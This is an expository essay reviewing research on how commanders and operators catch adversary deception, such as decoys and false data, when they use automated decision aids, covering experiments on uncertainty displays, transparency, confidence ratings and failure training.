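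The 1991 Gulf War shows how long such errors can go uncorrected. Coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 of Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) concluded that most, and possibly all, of these targets were decoys, ordinary vehicles or other objects that looked like launchers on the sensors. During the war, a pilot who saw a decoy burning would have taken it as evidence that the sensors were working well.

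### Software that looks for deception

An estimator can allow for deception by treating "there is a decoy in C" as a separate explanation and giving it a probability. That probability is hard to choose, because how often decoys appeared in the past is a poor guide if the opponent has saved them for an important day.

RAID's Deception Reasoning Module drew on several methods. Ownby and Kott describe one that combined the friendly side's observations with the resources a deception would require and what the enemy would gain if it worked. In the four-sector example, a decoy that took few resources and could draw the reserve away from a real attack on A should get a higher probability than one that took many resources and would gain the enemy little. The module also used risk-sensitive estimation, which gives extra weight to especially harmful errors. Such an estimator might keep warning of an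 attack on A even when C is more likely, because leaving A undefended would be a disaster.

In the first phase, RAID found four of nine feints and the staff found three, which is weak evidence that RAID could recognise deception. Ownby and Kott note that the difference is not statistically significant, although they found it encouraging that software could recognise such subtle behaviour at all. With only nine feints, RAID's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 79 per cent.

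Every unit was in view, so the module had no decoys or hidden forces to find. Ownby and Kott also don't report how many genuine moves RAID or the staff wrongly called feints. This matters because a system that called every advance a feint would have found all nine.

The enemy hid and used deception in the later games, but it did not know whether it was facing RAID or people, so it could not tailor its deceptions to the software. An opponent in a long war would have time to learn what the software fails to detect.

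An estimate's error depends partly on the deceiver's skill, so Kott and Milks judged the RAID software by comparing it with human experts who received the same reports. They show that the gap between the two stays roughly constant from one deceiver to the next, provided that each deception affects the software and the experts similarly. That assumption is reasonable for an enemy who is trying to fool whoever is watching. But car tyres on a bomber affect a classifier and a person very differently, so the RAID results may not apply to deceptions of that kind.

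Expecting decoys gives some protection against them. *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2024) analyses a mathematical game in which each side tries to observe the other's preparations and can use decoys to hide its own. Decoys are most valuable against a player who can force a battle. If that player expects decoys, they can reduce the player's chance of winning to no lower than one half. A player who tries to exploit the ability to force a battle without suspecting deception is the most vulnerable.

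Too much suspicion also causes errors. If software assumes a 30 per cent chance of a decoy in C against an opponent who has none, it will show 0.52 when the correct figure is 0.84. The commander may then hold back the reserve from a real attack. An opponent could cause this by letting the commander discover a few decoys, which would make every real unit look doubtful.

Language-model assistants seem poorly prepared for false reports. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested language models on 136 military scenarios and scored the quality of their decisions from 0 to 1. All the models did much worse when a large share of the intelligence was contradictory. One model scored 0.74 when 40 per cent of the information was missing, and considerably lower when the same share was contradictory. These results may underestimate the danger from a skilled deceiver, who would make the false reports agree with each other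 and so give a model or a person less reason to doubt them.

Researchers have long known about this problem. In *Studies and Analyses of Vulnerabilities in Aided Adversarial Decision Making*, a report for the US Air Force, Llinas, Drury and colleagues (1998) examined what information a data-fusion aid and its user each depend on and where an enemy could attack that information. They recommended more research on these weaknesses and on people's trust in automation. In *Knowing the Enemy, Dealing with Deception, and Situation/Threat Estimation*, Llinas and Sentz (2024) still found relatively little work on deception among researchers who build such systems.

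### Operators who received false data

The most direct experiments on people whose decision aid displays false data come from theses at the US Air Force Institute of Technology in the early 2000s. The experiments used simulated command systems, not modern AI.

For *The Effect of External Safeguards on Human-Information System Trust*, Fields (2001) recruited 56 operators of AWACS, the American airborne radar aircraft. They controlled simulated unmanned combat aircraft and had to stop hostile aircraft from entering protected airspace. In training, they were told that the system identified aircraft with 100 per cent accuracy, but that its data travelled over a network an enemy could attack. They could ask a separate AWACS crew to verify any aircraft's identity.

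Five minutes into the simulation, everyone received a message about an attempted attack on the network. About ten seconds later, two new aircraft appeared. For two of the four groups, the display showed a friendly aircraft as hostile and a hostile one as friendly.

Twenty operators destroyed the friendly aircraft. Three became suspicious, asked the AWACS crew and learned the aircraft's true identity. In Fields's analysis, the false data had no significant effect on whether operators asked for verification. Some said afterwards that they had been too busy to ask or had forgotten that they could.

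The training probably made operators more likely to accept the false data by presenting the system as perfectly accurate, so these numbers don't show how often they would accept it from a system with known faults. But the operators had also received a general warning, a specific warning seconds beforehand and a way to check, and most of those who faced the false identification still fired.

A second experiment gave 38 officers a simpler air-defence task, partly to reduce the workload. Some received false data that showed four friendly aircraft as hostile, and everyone rated their confidence in an aircraft's identity before attacking it. Fields concluded from the two experiments together that false data did not affect how much people trusted the system. Fields also concluded that people trusted the system less if they heard that an effective security team was protecting the network. This was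 the opposite of what Fields had expected, although the first experiment alone had shown no significant effect.

Training people to notice false data has not yet proved effective. In *The Effect of Contextual-Based Training on Artifact-Based Deception Detection*, Autrey (2001) had participants complete two command simulations, with training in between based on a theory of how people manipulate information in conversation. The results were inconclusive, and Autrey suggested that such training should be specific to the system and the kind of work. According to research Autrey cites, people detect lies only slightly better than chance even in conversation, where faces and voices provide cues that a false track on a screen does not.

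Distrust may not be enough either if the operator is busy. Daly (2002), in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, found that people who trusted an automated system more also used it more, but a heavy workload appeared to weaken this link. This is probably because busy people don't have time to check the system's information, so they keep using it even when they doubt it.

### A person beside the machine

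Armed forces often present a human operator as a safeguard against the machine's mistakes. To catch a deception, the operator needs evidence that the opponent has not also falsified, or must make different errors from the machine when looking at the same evidence.

The decoy in sector C shows how much independent evidence matters. Suppose a second source also reports a unit there. Like the first sensor, it reports a unit 70 per cent of the time when one is present and 5 per cent of the time when the ground is empty. The opponent still places decoys in C 30 per cent of the time when the unit is elsewhere.

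| Second source that also reports a unit in C | Estimate if the software ignores decoys | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| One that takes decoys for units as readily as the first sensor does | 99% | 56% |
| One that reports decoys only as often as empty ground | 99% | 94% |

An analyst who examines the first sensor's image and is fooled by the same decoys is like the source in the top row. The analyst's agreement rules out most accidental false alarms but hardly any decoys, so it raises the correct probability only from 52 to 56 per cent. A patrol that can see C up close is more like the source in the bottom row. If the patrol finds nothing, the probability falls to 26 per cent. A commander who hears only that "the software and a person agree" cannot tell whether the probability should be 56 or 94 per cent.

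People can also correct the machine without new evidence if the deception works only on machines. An analyst who looks at the satellite image of a bomber covered in tyres will probably correct the classifier immediately. The same analyst may be fooled by a wooden rocket launcher built to look real through a drone's camera. The analyst also has to look at the image before accepting the classifier's label, and automation bias makes that less likely.

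Fields's operators could check identifications with an independent source, the AWACS crew, but mostly did not. If the crew could expose 95 per cent of false identifications, but operators asked about only one in eight, the check would catch about 12 per cent of them. Getting operators to ask more often, or having someone else check routinely, would raise that figure much more than giving them a better source.

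The opponent can also deceive the officer who reviews the software's estimates. For example, a false radio message could persuade the officer to reject a correct estimate. If the software misidentifies 20 of every 100 contacts, and the officer corrects five of those mistakes but overrules six correct identifications, together they make 21 mistakes, one more than the software alone.

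## Displays and working practices that keep the operator informed

To correct a machine, an operator needs information beyond its answer, such as how uncertain the answer is, how the software reached it, or an independent opinion to compare it with. Designers can show the uncertainty and reasoning on the display. Commanders can change the procedure, for example by asking operators for their own estimate before they see the machine's. Few tests of these remedies included an opponent, and many measured decisions but not situation awareness.

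### Drawing the uncertainty

A single symbol on a map doesn't show the other places where a contact could be. Kirschenbaum and colleagues compared two ways of showing those places to submarine officers. One display listed several possible solutions (estimates of the contact's course, speed and range) in a table. The other drew the possibilities on the map and on related plots. Fifteen instructors from the US Navy's submarine school each worked through two single-contact scenarios, one with each display. They manoeuvred the boat to improve the solution and announced when it was good enough to fire a torpedo. The solutions came from a simulated technician and conventional tracking algorithms, not modern AI.

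The torpedo would have hit 80 per cent of the time with the drawn display and 62 per cent with the table. The improvement came from the eight instructors who taught subjects such as navigation. Their hit rate with the drawn display was 75 per cent, not far below the 84 per cent achieved by the seven who taught tactics. The tactics instructors' results did not depend on the display. Experienced tacticians can probably turn a column of ranges into a mental picture without help. The officers' remarks as they worked fit this explanation. Conclusions that could not be read off the screen appeared in slightly more of the remarks made with the table (31 per cent) than with the drawn display (27 per cent).

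This evidence is weaker than it looks. Every officer saw uncertainty in some form, because submariners would have found a display without it unrealistic, so the experiment cannot show whether displaying uncertainty is worthwhile. The drawings also contained more information than the table, which listed only the most likely solutions. The paper reports 27 hits and 10 misses, but fifteen officers with two scenarios each should produce 30 results, not 37. It also reports the 18-point gap between the displays as statistically significant, but even with 37 results split evenly between them, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five on an ordinary test.

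The best format for showing uncertainty may depend on what the operator needs to judge. Kirschenbaum and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people judged when a ship would reach a pier. An animation that grew larger or faster with greater uncertainty helped them, while spatial and numerical displays did not. A shaded region on a map suits an officer who wants to know where a submarine is, but it may not help much in judging when the submarine will reach a strait.

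Forecasts of enemy movement raise the same problem on land. In *Tactical Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a report for the US Navy, St. John, Callan and colleagues (2000) tested four versions of a battlefield map on 28 Marines. One version showed only the current positions of enemy units. The other three also showed where the units might be in six hours, using text, arrows along the most likely route, or "blobs" outlining all the ground a unit might reach. The Marines studied the map for five minutes, then used a copy without the enemy units to draw from memory where the units were and where they would be in six hours.

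Marines who had seen forecasts shown as arrows recalled the direction of movement better than those who had seen no forecast. The advantage of blobs over no forecast was weaker and could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.09). Text did not help, and no version improved recall of exactly where a unit would end up.

St. John and colleagues treat better recall as a sign of better situation awareness, but the Marines were recalling a forecast, and the experiment had no real enemy whose later movements could prove it right or wrong. Marines without a forecast had to work out the movements, and the researchers then scored them against a forecast they had never seen. The arrows also showed less uncertainty than the blobs, since each showed only a likeliest route. A display can therefore be easy to remember because it leaves out the alternatives. Many of the Marines suggested combining the two,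 with blobs for what the enemy could do and arrows for what it would probably do and when.

Probabilities can also go directly onto the map. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) describes a simulated operation in which an AI target-recognition aid's uncertain identifications appeared on a tactical map. The researchers paused the simulation at decision points to assess what users knew. One design printed the probabilities in a label beside each target, and the other showed a dot that users had to hover over to see them. Awareness was highest with the labels, which users could hardly avoid reading. The researchers acknowledge that they had few users and tried only two designs, so the result offers designers only tentative guidance. Labels would also crowd a map with 200 targets.

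Uncertainty can make less experienced people hesitate. In a second experiment, St. John and colleagues gave 120 Marines three short battle problems in which the size and make-up of an enemy unit were known, partly known or unknown. The Marines could act as if the unit were small, act as if it were large, or wait for more information. Those with less than about two weeks' experience in a command post waited more often as the uncertainty grew. Uncertainty did not affect the choices of the more experienced half, and neither rank nor years of service predicted what people chose. The problems had no correct answers, so we cannot tell whether the novices were too cautious or the experienced Marines too bold. An opponent who wants to gain time would benefit from the novices' waiting.

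An uncertainty display also shows only the uncertainty that the software can calculate. If a tracking program does not account for decoys, it will draw a small uncertainty region around a decoy.

### Showing the machine's reasoning

Transparency displays show what the software is doing and why. Many follow the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Its three levels resemble Endsley's but describe what the operator should know about the software. Designers usually add the levels cumulatively, so a level 3 display also contains levels 1 and 2.

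| SAT level | What the display shows | Invented example for a tracking aid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software's goals, intentions and proposed action | "Tracking contact 4. Propose a turn to the west." |
| 2 | The reasoning behind the proposal | "Range rests on two bearings and an assumed speed of 8 knots." |
| 3 | The expected outcome and its uncertainty | "The turn should narrow the range to between 5 and 7 miles." |

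In this example, level 2 helps an officer most in judging the adversary. An officer who has reason to think the contact is moving at four knots can see at once that the range must be wrong.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 studies of such displays, selected from 1,714 search results. About half were military. The nine that measured situation awareness found either an improvement or no effect. In one, adding information about constraints and uncertainty helped people understand and anticipate a simulated robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. In another experiment with a similar robot, more detailed reasons made no difference. Twelve of the 17 studies used non-experts, and some had as few as ten participants.

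The closest parallel to decision support is the six studies in which people accepted or rejected a machine's proposals. Only one of them, on missions flown jointly by a helicopter and drones, measured situation awareness. It found an improvement on SAGAT's factual questions but not on SART's self-ratings. The factual questions are the better measure, so this result is some evidence of a real benefit, but it comes from a single experiment.

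Where information appears on the screen also seems to matter. The review covers three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson in which licensed operators ran a simulated nuclear plant. In the first two, information about the automation appeared beside the components it controlled and elsewhere. Operators responded faster and reported lower workload. In the second experiment, messages also explained why equipment had failed, and operators rated their awareness higher. In the third, separate screens described what a plant-wide automated system was doing. Awareness did not improve, and operators detected fewer deviations in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the extra screens drew attention away from the process. A sonar operator studying a panel about the software could likewise miss a change in the contact's sound.

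### Accepting good advice and catching bad advice

Since that review, a group at the University of Western Australia has run a series of experiments that measure the effects of transparency more precisely. Participants choose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send to a search area. They weigh travel time, fuel and how easily others could discover the vehicle, and adjust for conditions such as rain along the route. A simulated aid called the Recommender proposes one vehicle, but it sometimes makes a mistake, such as leaving the rain out of its calculation. On the more transparent displays, a bar chart shows which conditions the aid took into account and how much it adjusted for each, so a participant can compare the chart with the map and find the error.

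Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people an aid that was 65 or 90 per cent reliable. With the less transparent display, people with the 65 per cent aid used its correct advice less than people with the 90 per cent aid. The more transparent display removed this difference. It also cut the average time for a correct decision from 18 to 13.5 seconds.

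The fuller display did not help people catch bad advice. People using it rejected 76 per cent of the less reliable aid's wrong plans but only 65 per cent of the more reliable aid's. With the less transparent display, people rejected a similar share of the more reliable aid's wrong plans, 67 per cent. Gegoff and colleagues think that people who trusted the aid did not examine the chart closely, although the researchers did not track where participants looked.

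Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found a similar pattern among 131 students, who each completed 200 missions with an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. About half of the students also saw a confidence rating with every recommendation. They learned in training that the aid was right 90 per cent of the time when it was "highly confident" and 60 per cent of the time when it was "somewhat confident", which matched its actual accuracy.

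| Condition | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Less transparency | 86% | 72% |
| More transparency | 91% | 73% |
| Aid "somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% |
| Aid "highly confident" | 91% | 64% |

More transparency made people more willing to accept good advice, but they still accepted more than a quarter of the bad advice. Students who saw confidence ratings were more sceptical on missions where the rating was lower. This helped when the advice was wrong but hurt when it was correct, and on average they did no better than students who did not see the ratings.

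The students' own judgement helped when the aid was somewhat confident. They chose correctly on about 82 per cent of those missions, far more than the 60 per cent they would have got by accepting all its advice. When the aid was highly confident, they were right about 88 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the aid. Relying more on confident advice was sensible in this experiment because the aid's confidence ratings were accurate. A good decoy can make a classifier both confident and wrong, and a high rating would then discourage the operator from checking.

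Confidence ratings did not help in a different task either. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had 56 students steer a simulated ship away from a collision with the help of an aid, and showed half of them the aid's confidence. Those students followed 75 per cent of its recommendations to turn and the others followed 72 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ratings may be part of the reason. They ran only from 65 to 80 per cent, while the aid was right every time on easy problems and 59 per cent of the time on hard ones. A student could hardly have learned from a rating of 67 that the advice on a hard problem was little better than chance.

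An explanation given beforehand had more promising results. In another experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students that the aid took account of the rules of navigation, which in this task favoured turning right to pass behind the other ship. The students followed 61 per cent of its correct recommendations to turn left, compared with 48 per cent in an earlier study whose aid ignored those rules. They followed 68 per cent of its wrong recommendations, compared with 85 per cent in the earlier study. However, these were separate experiments, and the aid's calculations had changed along with the explanation.

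### More awareness and more dependence

A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found that transparency improved situation awareness and performance. Pharmer and colleagues, who summarise it, report a large gain in accuracy and a moderate gain in speed. Transparency also made people depend more on the automation.

These findings are compatible. Someone who understands a good aid better has reason to follow it more often, and this accounted for most of the benefit in the 2024 experiment. But higher average awareness does not show that people became better at noticing the machine's mistakes. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency made people worse at telling correct advice from incorrect. Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 experiment measured awareness, so they cannot show what happens to it.

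The kind of error matters even more against an adversary. A display of the Recommender's reasoning could reveal its errors because they were errors of reasoning, such as overlooking rain that was plainly marked on the map. But if an opponent supplies a false radar return, the software may reason correctly from false data. An operator who checked every step on the display would then find no mistake and become more confident in the wrong answer. To catch the deception, the operator has to trace the estimate back to its sources and consider which of them the opponent could have falsified. None of these experiments tested a display designed for that purpose.

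### Letting the operator ask, or take part

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) found that letting people choose whether to see an aid's reasoning did not improve their use of the aid. It tested the idea that people might read the reasoning more carefully when they have asked for it than when it is always there. The study had 73 students in one experiment and 88 in another, and on some missions they could choose whether to see the fuller display. They chose it 41 per cent of the time, and about a fifth never chose it. In the first experiment, having the choice also raised their workload.

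In these two experiments, the fuller display did not clearly improve accuracy even when everyone had to have it, so they were not a strong test of letting people choose it. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their results with the group's earlier work, more transparency improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust.

When people asked for the reasoning may matter more than the lack of a benefit. In the first experiment, they asked for it on missions they had rated as harder (5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.9 for the others). Raising the penalty for a wrong choice made no reliable difference. Asking for help with hard cases is sensible when people can tell which cases are hard, but a successful deception makes a case look easy. A network defender who opens the detailed explanation only for puzzling alerts would not open it when an intruder had disguised a theft as a routine backup.

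Operators can also work with the evaluation of a suggestion instead of just reading it. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh studied this with AI systems that recommend a solution but leave the final decision to a person. Participants who worked with the evaluation benefited more than those who were only shown it. The researchers report that supporting people's judgement in this way improved situation awareness and performance and reduced over-reliance. This agrees with Endsley and Kiris's explanation of the out-of-the-loop problem, that people understand less when they watch a decision than when they take part in it.

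For a submarine crew, taking part could mean changing an assumption and seeing how the estimate changes. If the submarine has not yet turned and the officer halves the contact's assumed relative speed, the estimated range also halves, and the track still fits the bearings. The officer learns that the range depends entirely on a guess about speed, which a label reading "8 miles, moderate confidence" would not show. Because the method takes time and attention, it suits a contact that a crew follows for an hour better than a missile warning that leaves one minute. Nobody appears to have tested it against an opponent who is trying to mislead the crew.

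### Making an estimate before seeing the machine's

Asking operators to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's is meant to prevent anchoring. Submariners already do something similar when they check the computer's solution in their heads, a practice they call "mental gym", according to Kirschenbaum and colleagues.

The experimental evidence comes from other fields. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice about nutrition. One design required people to make their own decision before seeing the advice. With 199 participants, the designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. Participants disliked the most effective designs the most, which suggests that busy operators would look for ways around them.

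Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found a more serious drawback when 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-ray images with AI help. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion, perhaps because they wanted to defend their answer. The extra step did not slow them down.

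An independent first estimate is useful mainly because comparing it with the software's label shows which contacts are more likely to be mislabelled. Suppose an officer labels 75 per cent of contacts correctly as hostile or not, the software labels 90 per cent correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 70 per cent of contacts and be right about 96 per cent of the time when they do. When they disagree, the software will be right only 75 per cent of the time. The officer should still not overrule it without a further reason, but now knows which 30 per cent of contacts deserve a closer look. If the officer sees the software's label first and adopts it, the two will agree almost every time, and their agreement will be very little evidence that the label is right. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the same decoy fools them both.

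### Training on failures

In the uninhabited-vehicle experiments, all participants knew that the aid made mistakes, and they received feedback after each mission, yet they still accepted at least a quarter of its bad advice. A warning is evidently not enough, so trainers might let operators experience the aid's failures.

In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had twenty-four people manage a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some had experienced failures of the aid during training, while the others had only been told that it could fail. Those who had experienced failures later checked more of the evidence before accepting a diagnosis. But the training did not reliably stop people from following a wrong diagnosis; people can look at the right gauges and still not notice that the readings contradict the aid.

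Failure training can also go too far. People who see an aid make mistakes may stop trusting it even when it is reliable, as Dzindolet and colleagues found when people searched for camouflaged soldiers. Trainers therefore need to show operators both where the aid fails, such as near a noisy coast, and where it works well. They should also include failures that an opponent causes on purpose, in which several sources agree because they all report the same decoy. There seems to be no good evidence yet that such training works. The closest attempt is probably Autrey's training on false data in command simulations, and its results were inconclusive.

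### Someone to argue against the estimate

A commander can appoint a staff member to make the strongest case that the machine is wrong. In a 1990 meta-analysis of management experiments, Schwenk found that this practice, called devil's advocacy, led to better decisions than relying on a single expert recommendation. The critic doesn't have to believe the criticism, which may be a weakness. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that people who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking in a group than people playing a part.

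A language model could play devil's advocate when no person is available. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested one in group discussions. Their results suggest that groups relied on an AI's recommendations more appropriately when the language model argued against them. In a military headquarters, however, the model would probably read the same reports as the estimation software, including any that the enemy had planted.

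None of this research shows that a critic improves awareness of a hidden enemy, and there are reasons to use one sparingly. If the software is right nine times in ten, a critic who challenges every estimate will be wrong nine times in ten, and the staff will soon stop listening, much as people stop responding to a detector with many false alarms. Discussion can also take attention away from the battle, as it sometimes did in the MDC2 exercises. It makes more sense to use the critic only for decisions the commander cannot reverse, such as firing or committing the reserve, and to ask for a specific alternative, such as where the submarine is if this contact is a decoy and what the staff would then expect to hear.

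### Marking what nobody has searched

The MDC2 commanders tended to treat unsearched ground as empty. An obvious remedy is a map layer that shades each area by how recently and how thoroughly sensors have covered it. Search-and-rescue planners already use software that records unsuccessful searches and recalculates where a missing boat is likely to be. The calculation is therefore practical, although an adversary, unlike a missing boat, may move to avoid the searchers.

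No experiment seems to have tested whether such a layer improves awareness of a hidden opponent. Running one would be fairly easy. Commanders with and without the layer would fight the same simulated battle, and at each pause researchers would ask them which areas could still contain an enemy unit.

The layer would have to show how likely each search was to find a hidden unit, as well as where the drones have flown. As in the four-sector example, finding nothing is much weaker evidence that a sector is empty when the unit is well hidden. If the map shades a sector as "searched" regardless of how well a unit could hide there, the commander may again treat occupied ground as empty. The shading should also fade over time, because an enemy that has watched the drone leave can move into the sector it searched.
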